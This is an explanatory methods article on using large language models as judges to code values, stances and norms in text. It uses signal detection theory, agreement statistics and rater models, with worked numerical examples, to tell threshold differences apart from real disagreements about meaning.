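# Labeling thresholds and real disagreement among language models that code values in text

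## What it means for a language model to code values, stances and norms

Researchers in the social sciences and in AI now use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label the moral content of texts. The researcher gives the model a text and a list of categories, and the model returns a label for each category. The researcher then counts the labels to find, for example, how many sentences in a newspaper appeal to security, or whether one chatbot's advice favors tradition more often than another's. An LLM used this way is called a judge. Researchers use its counts to support claims about people, cultures and AI systems, but a different judge often produces different counts from the same texts.

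Even a single sentence can be difficult to code for values. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected short morals that people and models drew from plot summaries of novels, and asked two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which values each moral involves. One moral reads, in English translation, "Even in adversity, one can find strength and create something new." Gemini marked it for the value "achievement", but GPT-4o did not.

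Perhaps both judges read the sentence as a faint hint of achievement, which was enough for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. They would then differ only in their threshold, the amount of evidence a judge requires before it labels a value as present, and raising Gemini's threshold would end the disagreement. But they may also differ over what achievement means. Wu and Piper's instructions defined it as personal success through demonstrated competence, and defined self-direction as independent thought and action, with "creating" as one of its forms. A judge that counts creative effort only as self-direction would find no achievement here at any threshold, so the disagreement would be substantive. One sentence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because both predict the same pair of labels. The difference matters because judges that differ only in threshold may still put values or groups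 of texts in the same order, while judges that differ over meaning produce counts that measure different things under the same name.

### Codebooks, thresholds and reference labels

Coding means assigning texts to categories by written rules, which make up the codebook. Social scientists trained people to do this long before LLMs existed. Wu and Piper took their codebook from *MoVa* (2025), by Chen, Sun and colleagues, which brings together 16 labeled datasets and a method for prompting judges. The one-page codebook lists ten values with a one-line definition of each, and includes an instruction to answer 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is not.

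*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines value coding in general form. For a text *T* and each value *V<sub>i</sub>* with its definition *D<sub>i</sub>*, the coder returns *V<sub>i</sub>(T)* = 1 if the text appeals to the value and *V<sub>i</sub>(T)* = 0 if it has no clear connection to it, so one text can carry several values or none. The rule leaves open how clear the connection must be, so the coder has to set that threshold. Long definitions can also affect which values a model picks. A basic set for ten values runs to about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and when Zhu and colleagues put a full set of definitions into one prompt, the models tended to pick values from its beginning and end.

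Some methods use an explicit threshold. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) chose social media posts for human raters by having GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on each value and counting a value as present at 4 or above. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained smaller language models to give each value a probability and set the threshold at 0.18. Researchers can change these thresholds and see how the counts change. A judge that answers only 1 or 0 also has a threshold, but nobody chose it and it can't be determined from the prompt.

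To check a judge, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which usually come from people. These are often called "ground truth", which overstates their authority. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each text and used the majority label as a practical point of comparison, explicitly not as moral truth. Even trained human coders disagree. Epstein and colleagues showed raters a post whose message was that not every disability is visible. The raters all agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they split over humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble in judging other people's health, while others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. If they are right, better reference labels would not show that a judge is wrong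 to answer no to humility here.

### The coding schemes

Most studies of values in text use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for goals that people in every society recognize as guiding principles. The original version has ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Some differ only slightly, such as benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one meets often, and universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people and of nature. A refined version has nineteen values, mostly made by splitting the original ones. For example, security becomes personal and societal security, and benevolence becomes caring and dependability. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an argument that human cloning should be banned because identical people running around would only cause trouble.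 It is labeled societal security, although that value is never mentioned. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, placing values that share a motive next to each other and values in tension opposite each other. Confusing two neighbors is therefore a smaller mistake than confusing two opposites, although a plain yes-or-no count treats both mistakes alike.

Coders using codebooks of this kind mostly record whether a value is present in a text, not whether the text approves of it. Both of Wu and Piper's judges marked "power" in a moral warning that the quest for power can destroy a civilization. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures presence and approval separately. Its judge first identifies which Schwartz values a text involves, then scores each one +1 if the text encourages acting on it, −1 if the text discourages that, and 0 if the text is neutral. If two judges disagree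 about whether a warning against power counts as "power", they are applying different rules, and changing their thresholds would not resolve the disagreement.

Moral Foundations Theory, the main alternative, traces moral attitudes to five intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one of the datasets that Chen and colleagues use, a tweet blames America's troubles on parents and urges them to teach children to obey the law. The human label and the model's label are both authority. Some researchers add liberty as a sixth foundation. The model marked liberty in the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships", but the human reference did not include it. Most readers would probably side with the model there, so a study that treats every departure from the reference as the model's error may count some reasonable labels as mistakes.

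Stance coding identifies a text's position on a named target, such as a policy, a person or a claim. Tone is a poor guide to stance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) lists the usual labels as favor, against and none. Codebooks differ most over "none". *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), in which a judge codes chatbots' comments on politicians' posts, divides it into "neutral" for balanced or descriptive comments and "not sure" for vague or mixed ones. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts a non-committal answer as a refusal. The same cautious paragraph from a chatbot can therefore count as neutral in one study and as a refusal in another.

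Judges also differ mainly over whether a text takes a position at all. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two judges recorded which course of action a model's free-text answer to a moral dilemma recommended. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether an answer committed to anything, and when both found a commitment, they never read it in opposite directions. The judges would produce this pattern if they read the answers the same way but applied different thresholds for what counts as a commitment.

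When coding norms, the coder passes judgment on an act or an utterance. Machidon and colleagues include judgments of whether an action is morally wrong, whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable, and whether someone's expectation of how others should treat them is reasonable. For instance, in an invented case, "I missed the meeting because my train broke down" is a reasonable excuse, and "because I don't like Mondays" is not. Content moderation adds the labels "hateful" and "not hateful". The coder's own moral view affects the coding of norms more directly than the coding of values, because a coder can recognize an appeal to tradition without sharing it but can hardly call an excuse reasonable without finding it reasonable. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a person who promised to look after a grandfather's dog develops an allergy and finds the dog a new home. The human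 label marks the rule "do your duty" as relevant and the model's label does not, and again either explanation would fit.

### Who uses LLM judges

Lower cost is the main reason to code texts with a language model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes hand coding as expensive, slow and inconsistent between coders, though much of social science rests on it. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 articles published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used an LLM as a measuring instrument, for 50 separate tasks, 47 of which involved labeling texts. The number is small because the review covered only a few journals, and they publish slowly. The practices matter more than the number, since later work will copy them. In 29 of the 50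 tasks, the researchers named their concept with only a word or short phrase and did not try to define it. One prompt required a 1 or a 0 for whether a post was offensive, without defining "offensive". Two judges given that prompt can differ in what they take the word to mean as well as in where they set the threshold, and there is no written rule for deciding that either is wrong. For eight tasks, the articles reported no validation.

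The texts are often written by people, such as the posts from X that Epstein and colleagues studied or the news articles and party manifestos that Yeste and Rosso used. A growing share comes from AI systems. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude models to extract the values in 308,210 real conversations with Claude. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses an LLM judge to test whether a chatbot can fit its answers to a user's values, scoring 20,064 answers for each method. It justifies this by citing earlier findings that LLM labels match the human consensus better than individual annotators do. That holds for only some judges. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o without further training agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, and that it overtook them only after training on labels from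 posts where raters largely agreed.

Comparisons between AI systems depend most on the judge. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares the value priorities of twelve leading models over more than 300,000 scenarios, far more than human coders could read. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares the political stances of six systems, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. Both judges were also among the six systems, so each was scoring its own developer's answers. The study recomputed every result with each judge's scores alone, and the results held, which is good evidence against favoritism by either judge. This check cannot rule out a bias that both judges share. To check for that, the study relies on a human coder's labels for 700 of the classifications.

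### Prevalence and the two error rates

Suppose that 200 texts have reference labels for the value "security", and that a judge codes them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security present (reference) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Security absent (reference) | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that express the value, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The true positive rate is the share of texts with the value that the judge labels yes, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the value that the judge also labels yes, 30 of 150, or 20%. A researcher who had only the judge would report 70 of 200, or 35%. The three quantities fix that figure:

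judge's share of yes = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35.

A judge with a higher threshold applies the label less often to both kinds of text. If it labels 30 of the 50 texts that express security and 15 of the 150 that don't, its total is 45 of 200, or 22.5%. This is close to the true 25% because the 15 false alarms nearly offset the 20 missed texts. A count that matches the reference therefore does not prove that the individual labels match.

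False positives are a serious problem when a value is rare, as most values are. About half of Yeste and Rosso's sentences carry no label. The average is 0.58 labels per sentence across nineteen values, so an average value occurs in about 3% of sentences. A judge that found every one of those sentences but wrongly said yes to only 5% of the rest would produce more false labels than true ones. False positives are common in practice. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) uses a judge to sort AI-generated texts into hateful and not hateful, and the judge's most frequent disagreement with the original human labels was calling a text hateful when people had labeled it not hateful.

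### The Moralization Corpus

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a reference is made and how judges compare with people. The project looked for moralizations in German texts, meaning arguments that invoke a moral value to justify a demand. The researchers built a dictionary of about 3,000 words that hint at morality and used it to pull five-sentence passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. A passage can contain a moral word without being a moralization. For example, a passage that attacks a mayor for silence on child poverty and calls for politicians to answer for their mistakes counts as a moralization, but one about researchers who collect data on child poverty does not.

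Two annotators with a background in linguistics used a checklist to code each passage. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Six annotators then practiced on 200 moralizations, and the team revised the manual where they had trouble. After that, the six marked the values, demands and people in the remaining moralizations. Later, three experts rechecked the rejected passages in the test portion and found 278 moralizations that the first round had missed. In the finished corpus, moralizations make up 45% of the test portion and 18% of the remainder. The 278 additions account for about two thirds of this gap, so the prevalence in a set of reference labels depends on how thoroughly the coders searched. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the extra care the test portion received.

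To compare people with LLMs, the project leader, two doctoral researchers and two student assistants coded 150 test passages, using the same detailed prompt that the models received. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, coded the passages under seven prompts each. The students found moralizations in 23–24% of the passages, the experts in 38% on average and the models in 59%. In the corpus's own labels, which the project had produced, the figure is 73 of 150, or 49%, so the experts also found fewer moralizations than the reference. Becker and colleagues attribute the students' low rate to the everyday notion of moralizing, which is narrower than the project's definition and widens with familiarity with the project. A higher threshold for applying the label among beginners would produce the same numbers.

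The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two coders, and with PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence and for differences in how often coders answer yes. By both measures, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people did, and the experts agreed with one another most. The students' labels matched the models' labels better than the experts' did, even though the students' rate of yes answers differed most from the models'. The difference between two coders' rates of yes answers is therefore a poor guide to how often they agree on individual texts.

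People and models seem to disagree partly because they apply different thresholds. At least four of the five people agreed that a passage was not a moralization in 57% of cases and that it was one in 22%. The models agreed more often on yes than on no, as one would expect if people rarely say yes and models say it readily. Measured against the human majority, the models' 35 runs produced 729 false positives and 85 false negatives. On twelve passages, at least four fifths of the models disagreed with at least four fifths of the people, and a later review classed ten of the twelve as borderline. Detailed instructions in the prompt reduced false positives but increased false negatives, and added examples did the reverse.

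Other errors concern what the models counted as moralization. Many models labeled a passage as moralizing because it contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in plain description or inside a quotation. They also missed moralizations with an unstated demand, as when a writer deplores a state of affairs without calling for change. The demand was unstated in 43 of the 51 cases where a model missed only the demand. A stricter threshold would remove some of the false positives caused by vocabulary but make the models miss even more unstated demands.

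## The theory that separates a threshold from an interpretation

Raising a judge's threshold reduces false positives but increases missed texts, while a judge that reads texts badly makes both kinds of error at any threshold. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of where the threshold lies and how well the judge reads. Psychologists first used the theory to study how people detect faint signals, but it applies to any yes-or-no decision based on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give radiology as an example. In 1949 a speaker at the profession's North American society pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they required different amounts of evidence before reporting a disease. Radiologists later began examining all images with a low threshold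 and then re-examining the positive ones with a high threshold.

### Discrimination and criterion

The theory assumes that each text gives the judge some evidence for a value, and that the judge answers yes when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Texts that carry the value give more evidence on average than texts that don't, but the two groups overlap because some texts express a value faintly and others only seem to express it. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both curves have the same standard deviation (a measure of spread). The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the judge's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime").

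Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but a researcher with reference labels can calculate d′ from the true positive rate, *H*, and the false positive rate, *F*. The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a share into the point on a bell curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

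Put the peak for texts without the value at 0, the peak for texts with it at d′, and the threshold at *k*. Then z(*F*) = −*k* and z(*H*) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting one from the other cancels the threshold:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks:

c = *k* − d′/2 = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A negative c means a lenient judge, and a positive c means a strict one. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, d′ is 2 and the threshold is at 0.5, so c is −0.5. The observer says yes to 93% of cases with the signal and 31% of cases without it.

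The invented judge that coded 200 texts for security had *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.20, which gives d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. With the higher threshold, the rates were 0.60 and 0.10, so d′ = 1.53 and c = 0.51. Nearly all of the change is in the criterion. If d′ had stayed the same, the judge would have found 33 of the 50 security texts with the higher threshold instead of 30, and chance could easily produce a gap of three. Plain accuracy is a worse guide because it rises with the higher threshold, from 160 correct labels to 165. Most of the texts lack the value, so the higher threshold prevents more false positives than it loses correct detections.

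Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, reports these rates for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct labels were known in advance, and the judge checked each answer against a list of ten points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These rates give a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.9, so the judge discriminated very well and was lenient. The d′ is imprecise because it rests on a single rejected point. If the judge had rejected none of the points that were present, z(*H*) would be infinite, a problem researchers usually avoid by adding a small constant to the counts. The leniency was also uneven, with 25 of the judge's 85 errors falling on five of the 130 checklist lines. The wrong answers on those lines may have been especially easy to mistake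 for correct ones, or the judge may have misunderstood what the lines required, and the overall rates are consistent with either explanation.

Equal spread is often a doubtful assumption. Texts that carry a value range from open appeals to faint hints, so their evidence may vary more than that of texts without it. The unequal-variance version of the theory adds a parameter, *s*, the spread for texts without the value divided by the spread for texts with it. As a judge's threshold moves, z(*H*) plotted against z(*F*) traces a straight line with slope *s*, and d′ stays constant along that line only if *s* is 1. For example, if *s* is 0.8 and the peaks are two standard deviations apart (measured on the texts without the value), a threshold of 0.5 gives d′ = 1.7 and a threshold of 1.5 gives d′ = 1.9. The stricter judge would seem to discriminate better, although only the threshold has changed.

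Stanislaw and Todorov explain that yes-or-no answers cannot test the assumption, because they give only one pair of rates, and a single point doesn't fix a slope. Ratings can test it. A scale with four levels has three places to put a cut-off, and each gives its own *H* and *F*. The curve through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the value scores higher than one without it, which measures discrimination without assuming bell curves. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) estimated slopes for three small language models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence that it was correct. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. Coding values is a different task, but the result is a reason to ask judges for scores and check the spread before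 comparing their d′.

### What each kind of disagreement predicts

Suppose two judges draw the same evidence from every text and differ only in their thresholds for applying a label. The lenient judge labels every text that the strict judge labels, so they disagree only when the lenient judge applies the label and the strict judge does not. Both judges rank the texts in the same order, from least to most evidence. Lowering the strict judge's threshold to the lenient judge's level removes every disagreement.

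The gap between their rates of yes answers is also predictable. For any group of texts whose evidence has the same bell-shaped spread,

z(lenient judge's share of yes) − z(strict judge's share of yes) = distance between the thresholds

The right-hand side is the same for every group, and for every value if each judge applies one threshold throughout. The gap in percentage points, however, varies a good deal. If the thresholds are one standard deviation apart, the lenient judge finds a value in about 15% of texts when the strict judge finds it in 2%, and in 84% when the strict judge finds it in 50%. The first rate is about seven times as high for the lenient judge, while the second is less than twice as high. A researcher who compared the percentages might conclude that the judges disagree especially about the rare value, although the same shift in threshold explains both differences.

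Unlike a difference in threshold, a substantive disagreement leads each judge to say yes to some texts where the other says no. Suppose one judge takes "achievement" to include creative effort, while another excludes it but includes getting rich. A story about a penniless inventor will rank high for the first judge and low for the second. The first judge will also find more achievement in artists' biographies and the second will find more in business news, so the direction of the gap between them depends on the kind of text. Moving a cut-off would not resolve the disagreement, because the second judge would have to accept every faint mention of money before it accepted the inventor.

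The predicted equal shift across values is the weakest of these signs, because a judge may have a separate threshold for each value. Stanislaw and Todorov discuss experiments in which people needed stronger evidence to report a swear word than a neutral word. The participants may have perceived swear words less well, but they may also have been more cautious, since wrongly reporting one is embarrassing. A language model might likewise need more evidence to call a text hateful than to call it benevolent. The shift between two judges would then differ by label even if both understood each label the same way. A shift that varies between groups of texts for a single value is harder to attribute to thresholds, although differences in spread between the groups can also produce it.

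### Two cases with the same agreement

In an invented example, two judges code 100 texts for one value. In the first case, both mark the value in 10 texts, and judge A alone marks it in another 30. In the second, both mark it in 10, and each judge alone marks it in another 15.

| | Case one | Case two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both judges say yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only judge A says yes | 30 | 15 |
| Only judge B says yes | 0 | 15 |
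| Both judges say no | 60 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Highest kappa possible at these rates of yes | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| PABAK | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between the labels | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A pure threshold difference would produce case one. If judge A gave scores, raising its cut-off until it marked only 10 texts should leave the same 10 that judge B marked. In case two, each judge marks 25 texts, so neither is more lenient. Moving one judge's cut-off would leave at least 15 of the 30 disagreements. For example, raising judge B's cut-off would not add the 15 texts that only A marked, and lowering it would not remove the 15 that only B marked.

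The usual agreement statistics barely distinguish the two cases. Raw agreement, PABAK and alpha are identical. Kappa differs by 0.09, and most readers would call both values poor. The four counts at the top of the table are far more informative, but few studies report them.

Agresti's *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement* (1992) explains that a single number fails here because agreement has two components, how strongly the judges' labels are associated and how similar their overall rates of yes are. Agresti measures the association by taking pairs of texts in which each judge gives one yes and one no, and calculating the odds that the judges agree on which text gets the yes. These odds are the product of the two agreement counts divided by the product of the two disagreement counts. In case two they are (10 × 60) ÷ (15 × 15), or about 2.7 to 1. In case one the judges never disagree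 about which text gets the yes, so the association is perfect and their labels differ only because their rates of yes differ.

### What yes-or-no labels leave open

Even with all four counts, one-way disagreement is weaker evidence for a threshold difference than it looks. When one judge says yes to 40 texts and the other to 10, most disagreements have to run one way. Two judges who labeled at random at those rates would on average disagree on 36 texts in one direction and 6 in the other. If the judges drew related but clearly different evidence from the texts, with a correlation of 0.5, the split would be about 32 to 2. The 30 to 0 split in case one is still strong evidence against random labeling, but it is only two texts away in each direction from the split expected of judges who differ a good deal about what the value is. A fair test is to move a cut-off on the judges' scores until both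 say yes at the same rate, and then count the disagreements that remain.

Different definitions can also produce disagreement in only one direction. If judge A counts both approval of power and warnings against it as "power", while judge B counts only approval, A will say yes to every text B does and to the warnings as well. The labels would look the same as in case one. Scores would reveal the difference, since A would rate a fierce warning above a mild endorsement and B would do the reverse. Reading the 30 texts would also help. If they are weak examples of all kinds, a threshold explains them well, but if nearly all are warnings, the judges are applying different definitions.

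Random noise also makes these signs less reliable. A judge may answer differently when it reads the same text again, so two judges with the same concept and threshold can still disagree in both directions, as in case two. Running each judge twice is a partial check. If noise alone explained the 30 disagreements in case two, and both judges were equally noisy, each would also disagree with itself on about 30 texts. LLM judges can be much steadier than that. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat reliabilities above 0.95, but both also tended to favor answers in a particular position. Repeat runs can therefore show that a disagreement is stable, but not that either judge has read the texts correctly.

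Without a reference, a researcher cannot compute *H* and *F*, and therefore cannot compute d′ or c. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, makes this point about experiments in which people report whether they consciously saw an image. Researchers have no outside record of what a person experienced, so a "not seen" may reflect weak perception or a strict criterion for saying "seen". A researcher who has only a judge's labels faces much the same problem.

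Statistics computed without a reference do not fill this gap. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, on the checklist answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's labels and 0.523 for the error-free labels, although the judge had erred on 4.7% of its decisions. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers being judged differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The measure mostly reflected the set of answers being judged, but an outsider could easily have mistaken it for a property of the judge.

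A second judge adds information about relative thresholds and about order, but if both judges make the same mistake, their agreement hides it.

### The defects of agreement statistics

Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) ÷ (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

In case one, chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.10 on yes plus 0.60 × 0.90 on no, or 0.58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42 = 0.29. Judges with those rates of yes cannot reach a higher kappa, because they can agree on at most 10 yes answers. In case two, perfect agreement was possible and the judges fell far short of it.

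Kappa also changes with prevalence, even when the judges do not change. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, showed this for doctors diagnosing a disorder. Suppose two doctors each have an 80% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly, whether or not the patient has the disorder, and their errors are independent. If half the patients have it, the expected kappa is 0.36. If one in ten has it, kappa falls to 0.17. The same formula gives about 0.06 when prevalence is 3%, roughly the frequency of an average value in Yeste and Rosso's sentences. The doctors agree on 68% of the patients at all three prevalences. A low kappa for a rare value may therefore reflect its rarity more than any difference between the judges, so it is unsafe to compare kappas across values of different prevalence.

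Uebersax's larger complaint was that many different decision processes lead to the same kappa. In another of the 1987 models, doctors recognize 80% of the patients in each group with certainty and guess about the rest, and kappa is 0.80 at every prevalence in the calculations. Because kappa alone doesn't identify the process that produced it, it can't be used to tell whether raters differ in threshold or in understanding.

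PABAK avoids the dependence on prevalence by fixing chance agreement at one half, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. Because it is just a rescaled percentage, it ignores the direction of disagreements. It also makes judges look more reliable than they are when a value is rare. Two judges who each say yes at random to 3% of texts agree on 94% of them, which gives a PABAK of 0.88 and a kappa of zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses PABAK and a similar measure, Gwet's AC1, for its human annotators because kappa falls sharply when nearly all labels are the same. That is a sound reason not to rely on kappa, but with labels that uniform, a high PABAK is weak evidence that the annotators can recognize the exceptions.

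Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled. It can handle more than two judges, missing labels and ordered scales, which makes it popular in content analysis. The expected disagreement is computed from the pooled yes answers of all the judges. Judge A's 40 and judge B's 10 in case one become 50 yes answers out of 200, and so do the 25 and 25 in case two. Alpha is therefore 0.20 in both cases, and a difference in leniency between the judges affects it only by adding to the observed disagreement.

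Rank correlation is better suited to the purpose when judges give scores, because it measures whether they order the texts the same way and ignores a uniform shift. If one judge always scores a text two points above the other, the rank correlation is 1, although their scores never match. With yes-or-no labels, most of this advantage disappears. In case one the correlation is only 0.41, the highest value possible when one judge says yes 40 times and the other 10 times. Even with scores, the result depends on the choice of texts. If the sample consists of weather reports and blatant appeals to security, the correlation will be high even between judges who order the doubtful texts quite differently.

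How good a judge looks can depend on the choice of statistic. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains part of the gap. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the gap averaged about 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench and 0.90 on RewardBench.

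### Rater models before language models

Statisticians were looking for better tools than kappa long before anyone used an LLM as a judge. Uebersax proposed describing each diagnosis by a curve that gives the probability of a positive diagnosis at each level of severity. Severity is a latent trait, which researchers infer from the ratings because they can't observe it directly. The steepness of the curve corresponds to discrimination, or how sharply doctors separate mild from severe cases. The position of the rise corresponds to the threshold, or how severe a case must be before they diagnose it.

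Estimating such a curve takes more than two raters. In Uebersax's hypothetical study, ten doctors examine each of 100 patients, and the researcher counts how many patients receive zero positive diagnoses, one, two and so on up to ten. Each candidate curve predicts a different spread of counts. Of the five curves that Uebersax tried, one fit the invented data closely, with a misfit score of 3.2, and another fit badly, with a score of 160.7. A researcher could do the same with ten LLM judges at little cost. This version assumes that all the raters share one curve, so estimating each rater's threshold takes a further step.

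Uebersax's *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (1989) covers what can be inferred about raters' accuracy from their agreement when there is no reference to check them against. It presents one model for traits that are either present or absent and another for traits that vary by degree. The second model draws on signal detection theory and the theory behind educational tests. The method yields either an estimate of accuracy or only an upper limit, depending on how the raters reach their decisions. An upper limit is the more realistic hope for LLM judges, because models trained on similar data may share errors, which raise agreement just as shared accuracy does.

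The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) applies these ideas on a large scale. Experts, usually about five per country, rate conditions such as freedom from political killings on scales with verbal labels. They may apply those labels at different thresholds. As Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" In the model, a country has a true level *z* in a given year (unrelated to the function z), and expert *r* perceives *z* plus some error. The expert chooses category *k* if the perceived level lies between two personal thresholds, *τ<sub>r,k−1</sub>* and *τ<sub>r,k</sub>*. Each expert also has a reliability, which depends on the size of their errors. The model estimates the true levels, thresholds and reliabilities together, so a harsh expert's "somewhat" can indicate the same level as a generous expert's "mostly".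 Pemstein and colleagues add that five identical ratings don't prove that the experts agree, since differences in perception and thresholds can cancel out.

Thresholds are comparable only if experts rate some of the same cases, and most V-Dem experts know a single country. The project therefore asks some of them to rate a second country. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. Because everyone reads the same description, differences in the ratings come from the raters, not the countries. The team writes each vignette to fall near the boundary between two categories, where it is most informative about an expert's threshold.

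A vignette test for value judges would be easy to build. For security, it might include a mayor who demands more police because families must be safe, a resident who likes walking home under the new street lamps, and a council notice about a change of lamp supplier. Judges that rank the three in this order but differ in how many they label as security have different thresholds. A judge that ranked the supplier notice above the resident would be interpreting the category differently. Language models can also code every text in a study, which avoids the lack of shared cases that V-Dem faces.

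The V-Dem model corrects for thresholds better than it detects differences in meaning. It assumes that every expert knows enough not to rate higher levels systematically lower. An expert with a different idea of political killing would look unreliable in the estimates. Disagreement about meaning is easier to see in the vignettes. If experts order the vignettes for a question inconsistently, the project writes new ones, and in 2018 it replaced about 20% of the worst performers. V-Dem has good reason to discard these vignettes, since they reveal little about thresholds. A researcher who suspects that two LLM judges understand a value differently should keep such vignettes, because inconsistent ordering is the evidence to look for. Rasch models, which are used to estimate how strict LLM judges are, belong to the same family as the V-Dem model and also assume a common scale.

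### Whether a threshold is part of the meaning

One might object that thresholds and meanings cannot be separated in this way. A judge that marks security only when a text expresses it follows a different rule from one that marks security whenever a text could evoke it. It seems natural to say that the label has a different meaning for each judge, and calling one of them "lenient" makes a conceptual choice sound like a matter of temperament. Agresti also lists different perceptions of what the categories mean as a source of disagreement between raters.

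The objection is right that a threshold helps determine which texts fall under a label. But people who disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall can still agree on which of two men is taller, and their disagreement is much easier to handle than one in which somebody takes "tall" to mean "heavy". Similarly, if two judges rank all texts in the same order but draw the line at different points, a researcher can convert one set of labels into the other by moving a cut-off, which is impossible if the orders differ. It matters little whether one calls the first case a difference in threshold or a small difference in meaning.

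Whether "expresses" and "could evoke" are two points on one scale therefore depends on the texts. Most texts that express a concern for safety could also evoke one, so the texts that meet the stricter rule are usually a subset of those that meet the looser one. But a flat news report of a bombing may evoke security strongly while expressing no value at all, and a manifesto that lists public safety as the ninth of twelve priorities expresses the value but evokes it very little. Judges following the two rules would rank these two texts in opposite orders, which would be a substantive disagreement.

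If two judges differ only in their thresholds, moving the cut-off on one judge's scores should remove the disagreement, and so should a codebook that specifies how explicit an appeal must be. Moving the cut-off is the cleaner test because it doesn't change how the judge reads the texts. A clearer codebook may also correct a misunderstanding, so if it improves agreement, the judges could have differed in either threshold or interpretation. If they still say yes to different texts under the clearer codebook, but at similar rates, a threshold difference is unlikely to be the explanation, provided that both judges followed the instructions and answer consistently when run again.

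Changes that seem to move only a threshold can have other effects. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash choose the better of two answers, and gave them increasingly strict instructions not to be impressed by citations. The strictest instructions ended the models' preference for worse answers with citations. But the models also began to declare ties where human annotators saw a real, moderate difference in quality, so they had lost some of their ability to tell better answers from worse ones. Their accuracy on answers that were plainly right or wrong stayed at 93% or higher, so a check limited to easy cases would have missed this loss.

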